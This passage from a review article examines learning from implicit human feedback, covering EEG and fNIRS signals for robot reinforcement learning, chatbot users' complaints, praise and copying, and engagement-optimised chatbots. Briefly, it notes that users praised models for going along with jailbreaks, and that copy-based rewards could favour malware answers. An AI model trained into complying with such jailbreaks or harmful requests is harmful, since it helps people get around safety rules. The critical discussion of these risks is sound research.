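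The arm paper trained each person's decoder only on other people's recordings and still reports accuracies of mostly 70% to 90%. About 35% of the trials contained an error, so unless the researchers balanced the data, a decoder that never reported an error would have been right about 65% of the time. The decoders may also have partly learned to distinguish seeing red from seeing green. About a third of a second after the robot's head began to turn, a frame appeared around the square, green for correct and red for incorrect, and the two-second recordings probably include the brain's response to it.

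### How the recordings were matched to the arm

The arm can learn from these recordings only if the program plays one that matches what the arm has just done. If the arm knocks over the cereal box, the decoder should receive EEG from someone who has just seen an error. The paper mentions a streaming buffer that fed "time-aligned epochs" (short stretches of recording) to the decoder. But neither the paper nor Kim's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), gives a rule for choosing a recording to match the arm's latest movement.

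The program may have judged each movement itself and then played a recording of the matching kind, error or no error. In that case, a hand-written rule supplied the information about the arm, and the EEG only added noise. The dense reward is also a hand-written rule, so it would be unsurprising that the results approached those of the dense reward. Alternatively, the program may have played the recordings in order, whatever the arm did. The reward would then have been unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and something else would have to explain the improvement, such as random rewards changing how the arm explored.

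The experiment doesn't yet show that the arm learned anything from people's reactions, but two controls would settle the matter. Shuffling the recordings should remove the improvement if the match matters. Giving the agent the recordings' labels directly, without any EEG, would show how much of the improvement comes from the matching rule.

A training run had 150,000 steps. If the agent received a brain-based reward at every step, it used each of a person's 500 robot trials 300 times on average. A live observer who judged one step every three seconds, roughly the pace of the original trials, would need 125 hours to judge a full run.

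A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), describes recordings "streamed sequentially" to the decoder, which fits the second possibility but doesn't rule out the first. The researchers used the same public dataset and a similar task, but trained for 250,000 steps and changed the brain-based reward to $0.5-p$, which is zero when the decoder is undecided ($p=0.5$). They also varied the weight of this reward.

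| Weight of EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that low to moderate weights speed up learning and reduce collisions, but two of the three lowest weights increased the average number of collisions. The researchers attribute the drop in success at high weights to EEG noise, which a high weight amplifies. In the earlier experiment, however, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The standard deviations of the success rates were between 0.32 and 0.45, so chance could explain much of the pattern in both experiments.

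### From blood flow to a score for the agent

The fNIRS studies avoid the matching problem because their participants watched the behaviour that the labels describe. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026), 25 people each wore an fNIRS headband during three or four short tasks. The tasks used three simulated domains: a robot arm that moves a cube to a marked goal, a spacecraft that lands between two flags, and *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. In passive tasks, participants watched an agent and thought about how well it was doing. In active tasks, they controlled the agent themselves, so their brain activity also reflected their own performance and effort.

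In the passive tasks, the agent began each episode with a nearly optimal policy, but in some episodes it switched to a worse one and kept it until the end. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, gives the probability of a switch as about 0.3. The arm could fail by moving smoothly to the wrong place, which counted as suboptimal, or by making abrupt random movements and dropping or throwing the cube, which counted as the worst case.

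The researchers gave each moment three labels:

- The binary label is 0 for optimal behaviour and 1 for everything after the switch.
- The three-class label separates optimal, suboptimal and worst-case behaviour.
- The continuous label measures how far the agent's action is from the actions that ten nearly optimal policies would have chosen, averaged over the ten.

For the arm, the distance between the agent's action $a_t$ and the choice of policy $k$ in state $s_t$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, so the continuous label is

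$$E_t=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\lVert \pi_k(s_t)-a_t\rVert$$

Using ten policies is meant to allow for several good routes to the same goal, but averaging the agent's distances from them partly defeats this purpose. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and five policies steer one unit left while the other five steer one unit right. An agent that steers one unit left is at distance 0 from five policies and 2 from the others, so its error is 1. An agent that drives straight into the obstacle is at distance 1 from all ten, so its error is also 1. Using the distance to the nearest policy would fix this.

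The continuous label also isn't an advantage, although it looks like a finer version of the optimality label. It measures how unusual an action is, not how much the action reduces the expected return. A five-centimetre detour through empty space gets the same error as a movement that misses the cube by five centimetres.

The table shows F1 scores for the neural-network decoders. "Familiar" means the decoder was tested on new data from people in its training set. "Calibrated" means it trained briefly on about a fifth of a new person's data. Guessing scores 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three.

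| Task | Two classes: familiar | New person | Calibrated | Three classes: familiar | New person | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
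| Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Decoders clearly beat guessing in almost every task for people whose data they were trained on. For new people they did no better than guessing on average, and calibration raised the two-class F1 score only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.55. When good and bad behaviour are equally common, the F1 score is roughly the share of correct outputs for both, so it can be used to estimate how many reactions a decoder needs to tell two actions apart. A decoder that is right 70% of the time needs about 11 reactions to each action, as calculated earlier. At 57% it needs about 100, and at 54% about 310. If each independent blood-flow response takes five seconds, 310 reactions to each action take about 50 minutes of watching.

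The problem is worse for the continuous label. For familiar people, the predictions explained about 80% of the variation in the label. For new people, they explained only 1% even in the best case reported, controlling the lander, or 23% after calibration.

People's blood flow may differ that much, but the data preparation could also have inflated the scores for people in the training data. The decoder's input was a window of 5 to 7 seconds that moved forward in steps of 1 or 2 seconds. With a six-second window and a one-second step, neighbouring windows share five sixths of their data and nearly always have the same label. If the researchers divided the windows at random between training and testing, the decoder could score well because many test windows were near-copies of training windows. The paper doesn't report whether they kept each episode entirely in training or testing. Testing on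 new people avoids this problem, so those lower scores are a better guide to the decoder's performance.

Keeping viewers' attention is another difficulty. Participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring", and bored viewers may react less. Someone who supervises a robot all day will probably be bored too.

### Where to put the signal

A decoder of modest quality might still help if the learning algorithm uses it well. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower et al., 2026) tested this with a system called NEURO-LOOP. It used recordings of 21 people from the robot task, with the matching states, actions and rewards. A new agent learned the task both from its own experience in simulation and from these stored steps.

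The agent used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as if the goal had been wherever the cube ended up. It also replayed surprising steps more often. For each stored step, the decoder's output could change the reward, the target for the action value or the replay priority. The size of the change depended on the decoder's confidence and on a typical value for optimal or non-optimal steps. The baseline agent trained on the same stored steps without any brain signal, so the comparison isolates the signal's effect.

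Adjusting action values helped most. Adjusting priorities gave a modest but fairly consistent improvement, and adjusting the reward made little or no difference. Adjusting all three at once did about as well as adjusting action values alone. These results come from five training runs per condition. The signal helped most when the agent received the stored steps at the start of training. It helped somewhat when the steps came once the agent had reached a 20% success rate, and not at all when they came later.

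Santaniello and colleagues suggest that action values work best because they influence the policy most directly. This makes sense because the agent adjusts its policy towards actions with high estimated values, while a change in reward reaches the policy only after many updates. Hindsight replay may add to the difference. It recalculates the reward for the new goal, which can erase a brain-based adjustment. It can also make the adjustment inappropriate, since a movement that was wrong for the original goal may be right for the new one.

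The weak effect of reward agrees with Knox and Stone's finding that adding predicted feedback to the reward had no significant effect when people gave feedback by pressing keys. Santaniello and colleagues also call the weak effect consistent with the first experiment on the simulated arm. But the success rate in that experiment rose from 0.00 to 0.39 with the brain-based reward, which conflicts with a weak effect unless the improvement came from something other than the EEG.

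The choice of labels also mattered. In passive tasks, the continuous label worked best for adjusting action values and otherwise did about as well as the binary one. The three-class label did worst, though it still beat the baseline in most conditions. In active tasks, the binary and three-class labels beat the continuous one, and with both kinds of data together, the binary label did best. Santaniello and colleagues attribute the three-class label's weaker results to noise in its decoder, which had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for the binary decoder. Part of that gap comes from the number of classes, because guessing also scores lower with three. But a finer label helps only if the decoder can tell its levels apart, and finer labels made little difference for replay priorities.

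The best evidence that the signal matters comes from a test in which the researchers flipped the decoder's output with probability $\tau$. As $\tau$ rose, adjusting action values lost more of its advantage over the baseline, while adjusting the reward remained as ineffective as before. For a binary decoder, flipping multiplies the difference between its average outputs after good and bad steps by $1-2\tau$, so at $\tau=0.5$ the output is unrelated to whether a step was good or bad.

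With $\tau=0.5$, the binary decoder's output amounts to coin tosses, which shouldn't help an agent learn. Yet its performance in the passive task fell only to that of the three-class decoder, which generally beat the baseline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the adjustment itself, for example because it raises all the estimated values.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for a new person. The decoder for the passive robot task scored 0.72 for familiar people and 0.54 for new ones, so the difference between its average outputs falls from about 0.44 to 0.08. This is equivalent to flipping about 40% of the verdicts, which would probably remove most of the benefit. NEURO-LOOP trained its decoders on data from all available participants, and the paper doesn't report whether the agent learned only from recordings left out of the decoder's training. If the agent also learned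 from recordings used in that training, the decoder's verdicts may have been more accurate than its F1 scores suggest.

### Whose judgment does the decoder report?

The noise test shows that the decoder's outputs contain useful information about the agent's actions, but not that this information comes from what participants thought of those actions. In all these experiments, the labels came from a script or from nearly optimal policies, and nobody asked the participants what they thought. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect the participants' judgment.

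For example, suppose most people prefer a robot arm to move slowly near a glass, but the nearly optimal policies move fast. The labels then mark slow movements as errors. If people relax when the arm slows down, the decoder learns to associate relaxed brain activity with errors. It could score well in tests and still teach the robot to move fast near the glass, the opposite of what most people want.

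A decoder may also respond to things that merely correlate with the labels. The worst-case arm jerked and threw its cube, which could startle someone who had no idea what the goal was. The passive agent always started well and failed later, so a slow change in blood flow over an episode would partly predict the label even if the viewer wasn't thinking about the task.

An experiment could separate judgment from such cues by showing the same movements to people with different goals. Half the participants would be paid when the cube lands on a red mark, and the other half when it lands on a blue one. The decoder's output reflects an evaluation if it depends on which mark a viewer is paid for, and the movement if it is the same for both groups.

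Ehrlich and Cheng's task already has part of this design. A head turn to the left was correct in some trials and wrong in others, so the movement alone didn't reveal the label. Apart from any effect of the coloured frame, the brain response to the robot must reflect a comparison with the target, but it could still be surprise rather than disapproval. Their two error rates offer a way to test which it is. Suppose a correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and surprise is 1 minus the probability of the event.

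| What the response expresses | 20% errors: wrong turn | 20% errors: correct turn | 50% errors: wrong turn | 50% errors: correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surprise | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the brain response reflects reward, it does not change with the error rate. If it reflects advantage, it shifts with the error rate, but the difference between wrong and correct turns stays the same. If it reflects only surprise, that difference disappears when half the turns are wrong. The comparison assumes that people notice the error rate within a block of 50 trials. It would need no new recordings and could show whether an error-related potential carries the information COACH requires.

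During live training, the agent would make fewer mistakes as it learned, so false alarms would become a larger share of all alarms. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time about both good and bad actions. If 35% of the actions are wrong, as in Ehrlich and Cheng's trials, 68% of its alarms are genuine. That share falls to 17% when only 5% of the actions are wrong. The brain's response may also change, since rare errors are more surprising and a familiar task is less interesting.

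Replayed recordings can't show how people's responses change as an agent improves. Both the first arm paper and NEURO-LOOP leave live training to future work, although Ehrlich and Cheng cite earlier studies that used error-related potentials as feedback for robots learning movements, sorting objects or imitating gestures. A live test should include new participants and a control group of agents that receive another person's brain signals. If the control agents learn just as well, the improvement doesn't come from the observer's reactions.

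## Conversation logs: what users' replies and copying reveal

Chatbot conversations record how users respond. Users correct mistakes, repeat requests, say thank you and copy answers. Collecting this feedback doesn't require the camera or headband needed for experiments with faces and brain signals.

Most research on conversation logs uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they agreed to share their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a website where people compare models, so more of the users are testing a model than trying to get something done.

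| Signal | Example | What it suggests about the last answer | What researchers can make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request in other words | It missed the point | A preference pair: the answer before and the answer after |
| Correction | "No, I wanted..." | It was wrong in a particular way | A guide for a better answer, or a score for each word |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's incorrect" | It was wrong | A negative label |
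| Request to clarify | "Are you sure?" | It was incomplete or doubtful | A weak negative label |
| Thanks or praise | "Thank you!" | It was good | An answer to imitate |
| Copying | Text pasted into a document | It was useful | A positive label for a reward model |

The first five categories come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which calls such replies explicit cues because they openly refer to the answer. The replies still count as implicit feedback here because users aren't trying to train the model.

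### How often users give feedback

One of the paper's authors read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one turn. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback. The 101 pieces of feedback included 37 rephrasings, 24 requests to clarify and 31 complaints, 18 of which included a correction. Only 9 were positive, probably because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain little by thanking it.

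Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They also labelled 74 LMSYS conversations and found feedback in 43 of the second messages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in all 74 of these conversations, so they don't show how common feedback is.

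*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure for WildChat. GPT-4 detected signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations.

Much of the gap is probably due to differences in definition. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. But a user who likes the plot and wants to refine it would write the same thing.

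Automatic detectors also make many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector flagged 134 passages in their labelled conversations, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 others. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a new prompt with examples. In the conversations where they had labelled every message, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. It classified 42% of the messages correctly, whereas flagging every message would have been correct for 67%, the share that contained feedback.

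### Imitating praised answers

The simplest way to use these labels is to train a model on the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their detector on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, found 173,859 pieces of feedback, and trained three models on 8,448 answers that had received positive feedback. The largest, Mistral 7B, beat the version without this training in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

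But the untrained version had never learned to hold a conversation. When the researchers trained it on the same number of randomly chosen chats, it won 75% of comparisons, so 25 of the 28 percentage points above 50% came without any feedback. Adding answers that users had complained about raised the result to 79%. This step used KTO, which trains on separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

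Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, with mixed results. When they trained another model, Vicuna 7B, on feedback from LMSYS, its score stayed the same on one benchmark and fell on another. One reason may be that users sometimes praise answers that a model shouldn't imitate. Messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety rules. Training a model to earn such praise would teach it to comply with jailbreaks.

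### Turning complaints into preference pairs

A preference pair contains two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. When a user complains, the next answer is an obvious candidate for the better one. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind this:

$$\mathbb E\big[R(y_{\text{after}})-R(y_{\text{before}})\mid \text{the reply contains feedback}\big]>0$$

Here $R$ is the user's hidden satisfaction with an answer, and $y_{\text{before}}$ and $y_{\text{after}}$ are the answers before and after the user's reply. The paper claims only that this holds on average. It can fail if the model misunderstands the complaint, the reply moves on to the next part of the task, or the user's goal changes.

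Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to compare the answers before and after a user's complaint. When the model received the complaint as well as the request, it scored the later answer higher in 58% of LMSYS pairs and 74% of WildChat pairs. By this rough measure, labeling the later answer as better would be wrong for 42% of the LMSYS pairs and 26% of the WildChat pairs.

Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by having a stronger model write the better answer. They first score users' satisfaction, building on an earlier method called SPUR. SPUR used GPT-4 to compare conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down and list the typical signs of each. Shi and colleagues adapted these into nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4 then checks every message for these signs. Its labels agreed moderately well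 with human experts' labels for dissatisfaction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better for satisfaction (0.69).

The answer that provoked the dissatisfaction becomes the worse answer in the pair. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example short and direct answers, and uses this summary as an instruction for writing the better answer. GPT-4 is also instructed to be safe, in case the user wants harmful content. The researchers used the resulting 20,281 samples to train small models, first to imitate the better answers and then to prefer them to the worse ones.

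After training that used user feedback, Microsoft's Phi 3 improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. These scores are adjusted for answer length because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Phi 3 reached 32.5% without any user feedback when it was trained on a different set of prompts, with GPT-4 writing and judging all the answers. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating GPT-4. Without the length adjustment, the version trained without user feedback did slightly better, at 38.4% compared with 36.6%.

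User feedback made a bigger difference when the small models wrote their own training answers. Qwen 2 scored 42.6% with users' preferences as instructions and 38.3% with GPT-4 choosing the best of five answers. This is better evidence that users' complaints contain useful information, although GPT-4 also removed pairs whose "better" answer didn't follow the user's wishes.

Complaints are a biased sample of what users want. Shi and colleagues warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, so a model trained on their complaints may lose qualities that other users liked but never mentioned.

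### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the complaint from the effect of a stronger model. For each conversation with a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one based on the original request alone and the other on the request, the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate one kind of answer or the other, using about 20,000 conversations each time. As a control, they also used new answers to randomly chosen requests.

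The evaluation used MTBench, which has 80 two-part questions, and 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are longer and harder. Higher scores are better.

| Training answers | MTBench: Vicuna | MTBench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint not used | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
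| LMSYS, complaint used | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MTBench score in three of four cases and left it unchanged in the fourth, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four, by 4 to 20 points. Choosing conversations with complaints instead of random ones didn't reliably help either. Detector errors may be part of the reason, since only 30% of the messages the detector labelled as negative feedback in the fully labelled conversations were negative.

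Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the different results on the two benchmarks. Training on complaints might help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Or it might teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it is precise. WildBench questions leave less to guess because they average about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for MTBench.

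The second explanation is plausible because the model learns to give the revised answer to the original request without seeing the complaint. If someone asks in English for a summary and then says it should have been in French, the model learns to answer the English request in French, which is wrong for almost everyone else. When Liu and colleagues' reward model received only the original request, it preferred the complaint-based answer to the fresh one 19% of the time in LMSYS and 9% in WildChat. When it also received the complaint, it still preferred the complaint-based answer less than half the time (48% and 44%).

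Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini's prompt included the old answer only when it also included the complaint. The model may have patched a weak answer instead of writing a good one, which would matter most on hard questions. A fairer comparison would give it the request and the complaint but not the old answer.

Other researchers still use the content of replies. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), a model ignores small talk and new questions, turns the rest into rules that state what to do, and revises the answer to follow them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information that a language model can't find by itself.

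### Learning from the next message without a reward model

A complaint about an answer of 300 words may concern only ten of them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that gives each token its own score. It relies on the fact that a language model can often tell from a complaint what it should have written. The method, called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), works as follows:

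1. The model writes an answer $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$, and the program stores the probability of each token.
2. The user sends the next message, $o$.
3. The program gives the same model the conversation again, this time with $o$ included as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program only calculates how probable each token of the old answer would now be.
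4. Each token $y_i$ gets a score, which is positive if the message made the token more probable and negative if it made it less probable:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

5. The program adjusts the model so that tokens with positive scores become more likely in answers to $x$ alone, and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Here $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before $y_i$. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 6%. The comma's score is $\log(0.06/0.6)=-2.3$, so the model learns to stop after "YES". If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 50% to 60%, "YES" scores 0.18 and the model keeps it.

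The scores are close to zero when the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, such as when a user requests an email and then asks for a sum. Sometimes they are slightly positive, as if a change of subject counted as mild approval.

### Are the token scores advantages?

Kleine Buening and colleagues call $A_i$ an advantage. True advantages average zero under the agent's policy, but these scores don't. If $\pi(k)$ is the probability of token $k$ before the user's message and $\pi_o(k)$ its probability afterwards, the average is

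$$\sum_k \pi(k)\log\frac{\pi_o(k)}{\pi(k)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_o)\le 0$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens with a probability of 50% each, and the message changes this to 80% and 20%. Their scores are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22.

This difference is harmless when the model learns from its own answers. The average is the same whichever token the model picks, so it cancels out of the expected update, just as an amount that depends only on the state does in COACH. Adding 0.22 to both scores gives 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero and produce the same expected update as the original scores.

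The scores therefore work like advantages in the algorithm, but they measure agreement with the model's own second thoughts, not the user's satisfaction. The two would coincide if the message changed the probabilities in a particular way:

$$\pi_o(k)\propto\pi(k)\,e^{Q(k)}$$

Here $Q(k)$ is the action value of token $k$ for the user. The score would then equal $Q(k)$ minus an amount that is the same for all tokens, but the method doesn't ensure this. For example, if the model takes "shorter, please" to mean that it should drop a safety warning, it will penalise the warning.

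The paper also argues that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. It assumes that users choose replies according to that reward, and that the model treats a reply as evidence about which answer came before it, following Bayes' rule. Averaged over the user's possible replies, the score of a whole answer is then

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the hidden reward. The second term would be harmless if it depended only on the conversation $x$, but it also depends on the answer $y$ and can cancel the reward completely.

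Suppose the model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, and the user always replies "thanks" to the good one and "wrong" to the bad one. By Bayes' rule, after "wrong" the answer was certainly the bad one, so its probability doubles from 50% to 100%. After "thanks", the probability of the good answer doubles too. Both answers get a score of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the model learns nothing about which is better. In practice, the method can work because the model is prompted to use the reply as guidance, so "wrong" makes the bad answer less likely, whereas under Bayes' rule it would make it more likely.

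### Results of the token-level method

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The table shows results for two of the models, as percentages. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use an AI judge, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
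|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Token scores, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Token scores, random WildChat chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Token scores, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 51.2 |

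Most of the gains are small, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. The largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, is for the model the researchers also used to choose the learning rate. Two Olmo models improved by at most 1.8 points on any test. Imitating the logged answers made Qwen3-4B much worse on most tests, so the gains from token scores don't come from copying the older models that wrote those answers.

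Because other models wrote the answers, the scores don't cancel as neatly as they do when a model learns from its own answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their objective is biased here. They also didn't test replacing each reply with one from an unrelated conversation. If the gains then disappeared, that would show they come from what users said and not from the extra prompt.

The paper's results on adapting to individual users are more striking. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers for beginners, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges in over 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adapted. However, another language model played the user and also judged the results. It was told to comment briefly and only on its preferences, whereas actual users rarely state theirs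 so consistently.

### Copying as incomplete feedback

Many satisfied users don't reply at all, but some copy the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study how to train a reward model on copies and similar actions. They assume that a copy requires two things:

$$Y=Y^*\times T$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copies the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if they like it, and $T$ is 1 if they are inclined to act on an answer they like. The user copies the answer only when $Y^*$ and $T$ are both 1, so a copy shows that they liked it. The absence of a copy is much weaker evidence that they disliked it, because they may have liked it without being inclined to act on it.

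For example, suppose users like 60% of answers, copy 20% of those they like, and copy none of the rest. They then copy 12% of all answers. Another 48% are liked but not copied, so users like about 55% of the uncopied answers. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong about more than half of them.

People copy facts and code more often than conversation, which can make the naive model rank answers incorrectly. Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and copy half of those, while they like 80% of answers in casual conversation and copy 5% of those. They then copy 30% of all the factual answers and 4% of the conversational ones, so the naive model rates the factual answers far higher even though users like them less. If users copied the same fraction of the answers they liked in every context, the model would underestimate every answer by the same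 factor but still rank them correctly.

This matters less if training only compares answers to the same question, but copying rates can vary between those answers too. If users like a code snippet 50% of the time and copy half of the ones they like, they copy 25%. If they like a written explanation 70% of the time but copy a tenth of the ones they like, they copy 7%. A model trained with copying as the reward would learn to produce snippets even though users like explanations more often.

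### Estimating liking and copying together

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators at once. One estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability $t$ that they would act on it if they liked it. Both can vary from answer to answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

$$w=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

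With $p=0.6$ and $t=0.2$, this gives $0.48/0.88=0.55$, as before. For copied answers, $w$ is 1. Instead of labelling uncopied answers as bad, the method trains the first estimator with $w$ as a partial label, by minimising the average of

$$-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$$

It trains the second estimator the same way, using the probability that the user was inclined to act. It then recalculates the partial labels from the new estimates and repeats the process.

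The derivation assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike, which fails when someone copies a wrong answer to show it to a colleague. It also assumes that, for a given question and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of how inclined they are to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the partial labels are correct, but the method calculates those labels from the estimates it is trying to learn.

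This circularity is a serious problem because the copying rate depends only on the product of $p$ and $t$. Suppose the method starts with $p=0.2$ and $t=0.6$ in the example, whose product matches the observed copying rate of 0.12. The partial label for an uncopied answer is then $0.08/0.88=0.09$, and the new estimate of the share of answers users like is $0.12+0.88\times0.09=0.20$. The estimate stays at 20%, although users actually like 60% of the answers. More copying data wouldn't correct this. The method needs outside information, such as ratings from a sample of users, or a change to the interface that makes copying easier without affecting how much people like the answers.

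The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three data sets in which people or GPT-4 had rated answers. They used the ratings to simulate which answers users would copy, trained reward models on the simulated copying, and compared the predictions with ratings the models hadn't seen. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that each model explained.

| Data set | Uncopied treated as bad | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
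|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on this measure every time, but another method had a smaller average absolute error on two of the three data sets. The naive model did much worse than ImplicitRM when few liked answers led to copies, and the gap narrowed as copies became more common.

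However, the simulation leaves out the main difficulty, because a simulated user's chance of acting depended only on the answer's rating, not on the type of question or the answer's style. It therefore doesn't test whether ImplicitRM can correct for people copying code more often than conversation. Without learning $t$, the predictions were worse, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that copying rates vary between answers. But they froze the part that learns $t$ instead of replacing it with a single learned rate, so the worse predictions may only mean that the frozen rate was wrong.

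A final test used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chatbots to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one chatbot responded safely 92.6% of the time with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% with the naive reward model and 90.6% with the best other method. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a simulated user "liked" an answer if it was relatively harmless. Training on what real users copy could instead make chatbots less safe, because someone who asks for malware is likely to copy the answer that contains it.

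## Live products: what happens when user behaviour sets the objective

Wang and colleagues had to simulate copying, but a company with a product can train a system on what its users actually do and test it on other users. An A/B test randomly assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the system. The companies themselves reported all the live-test results below, and outsiders can't check them.

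### Conversations that last longer

Chai Research runs an app with chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on its users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press the button for a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. The chatbot, a version of GPT-J, drafted four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. Choosing replies this way changes the policy without changing the chatbot's weights.

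Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The company says it uses at least 10,000 users per group in such tests. The table shows the changes Chai reports relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users who were active on day 30.

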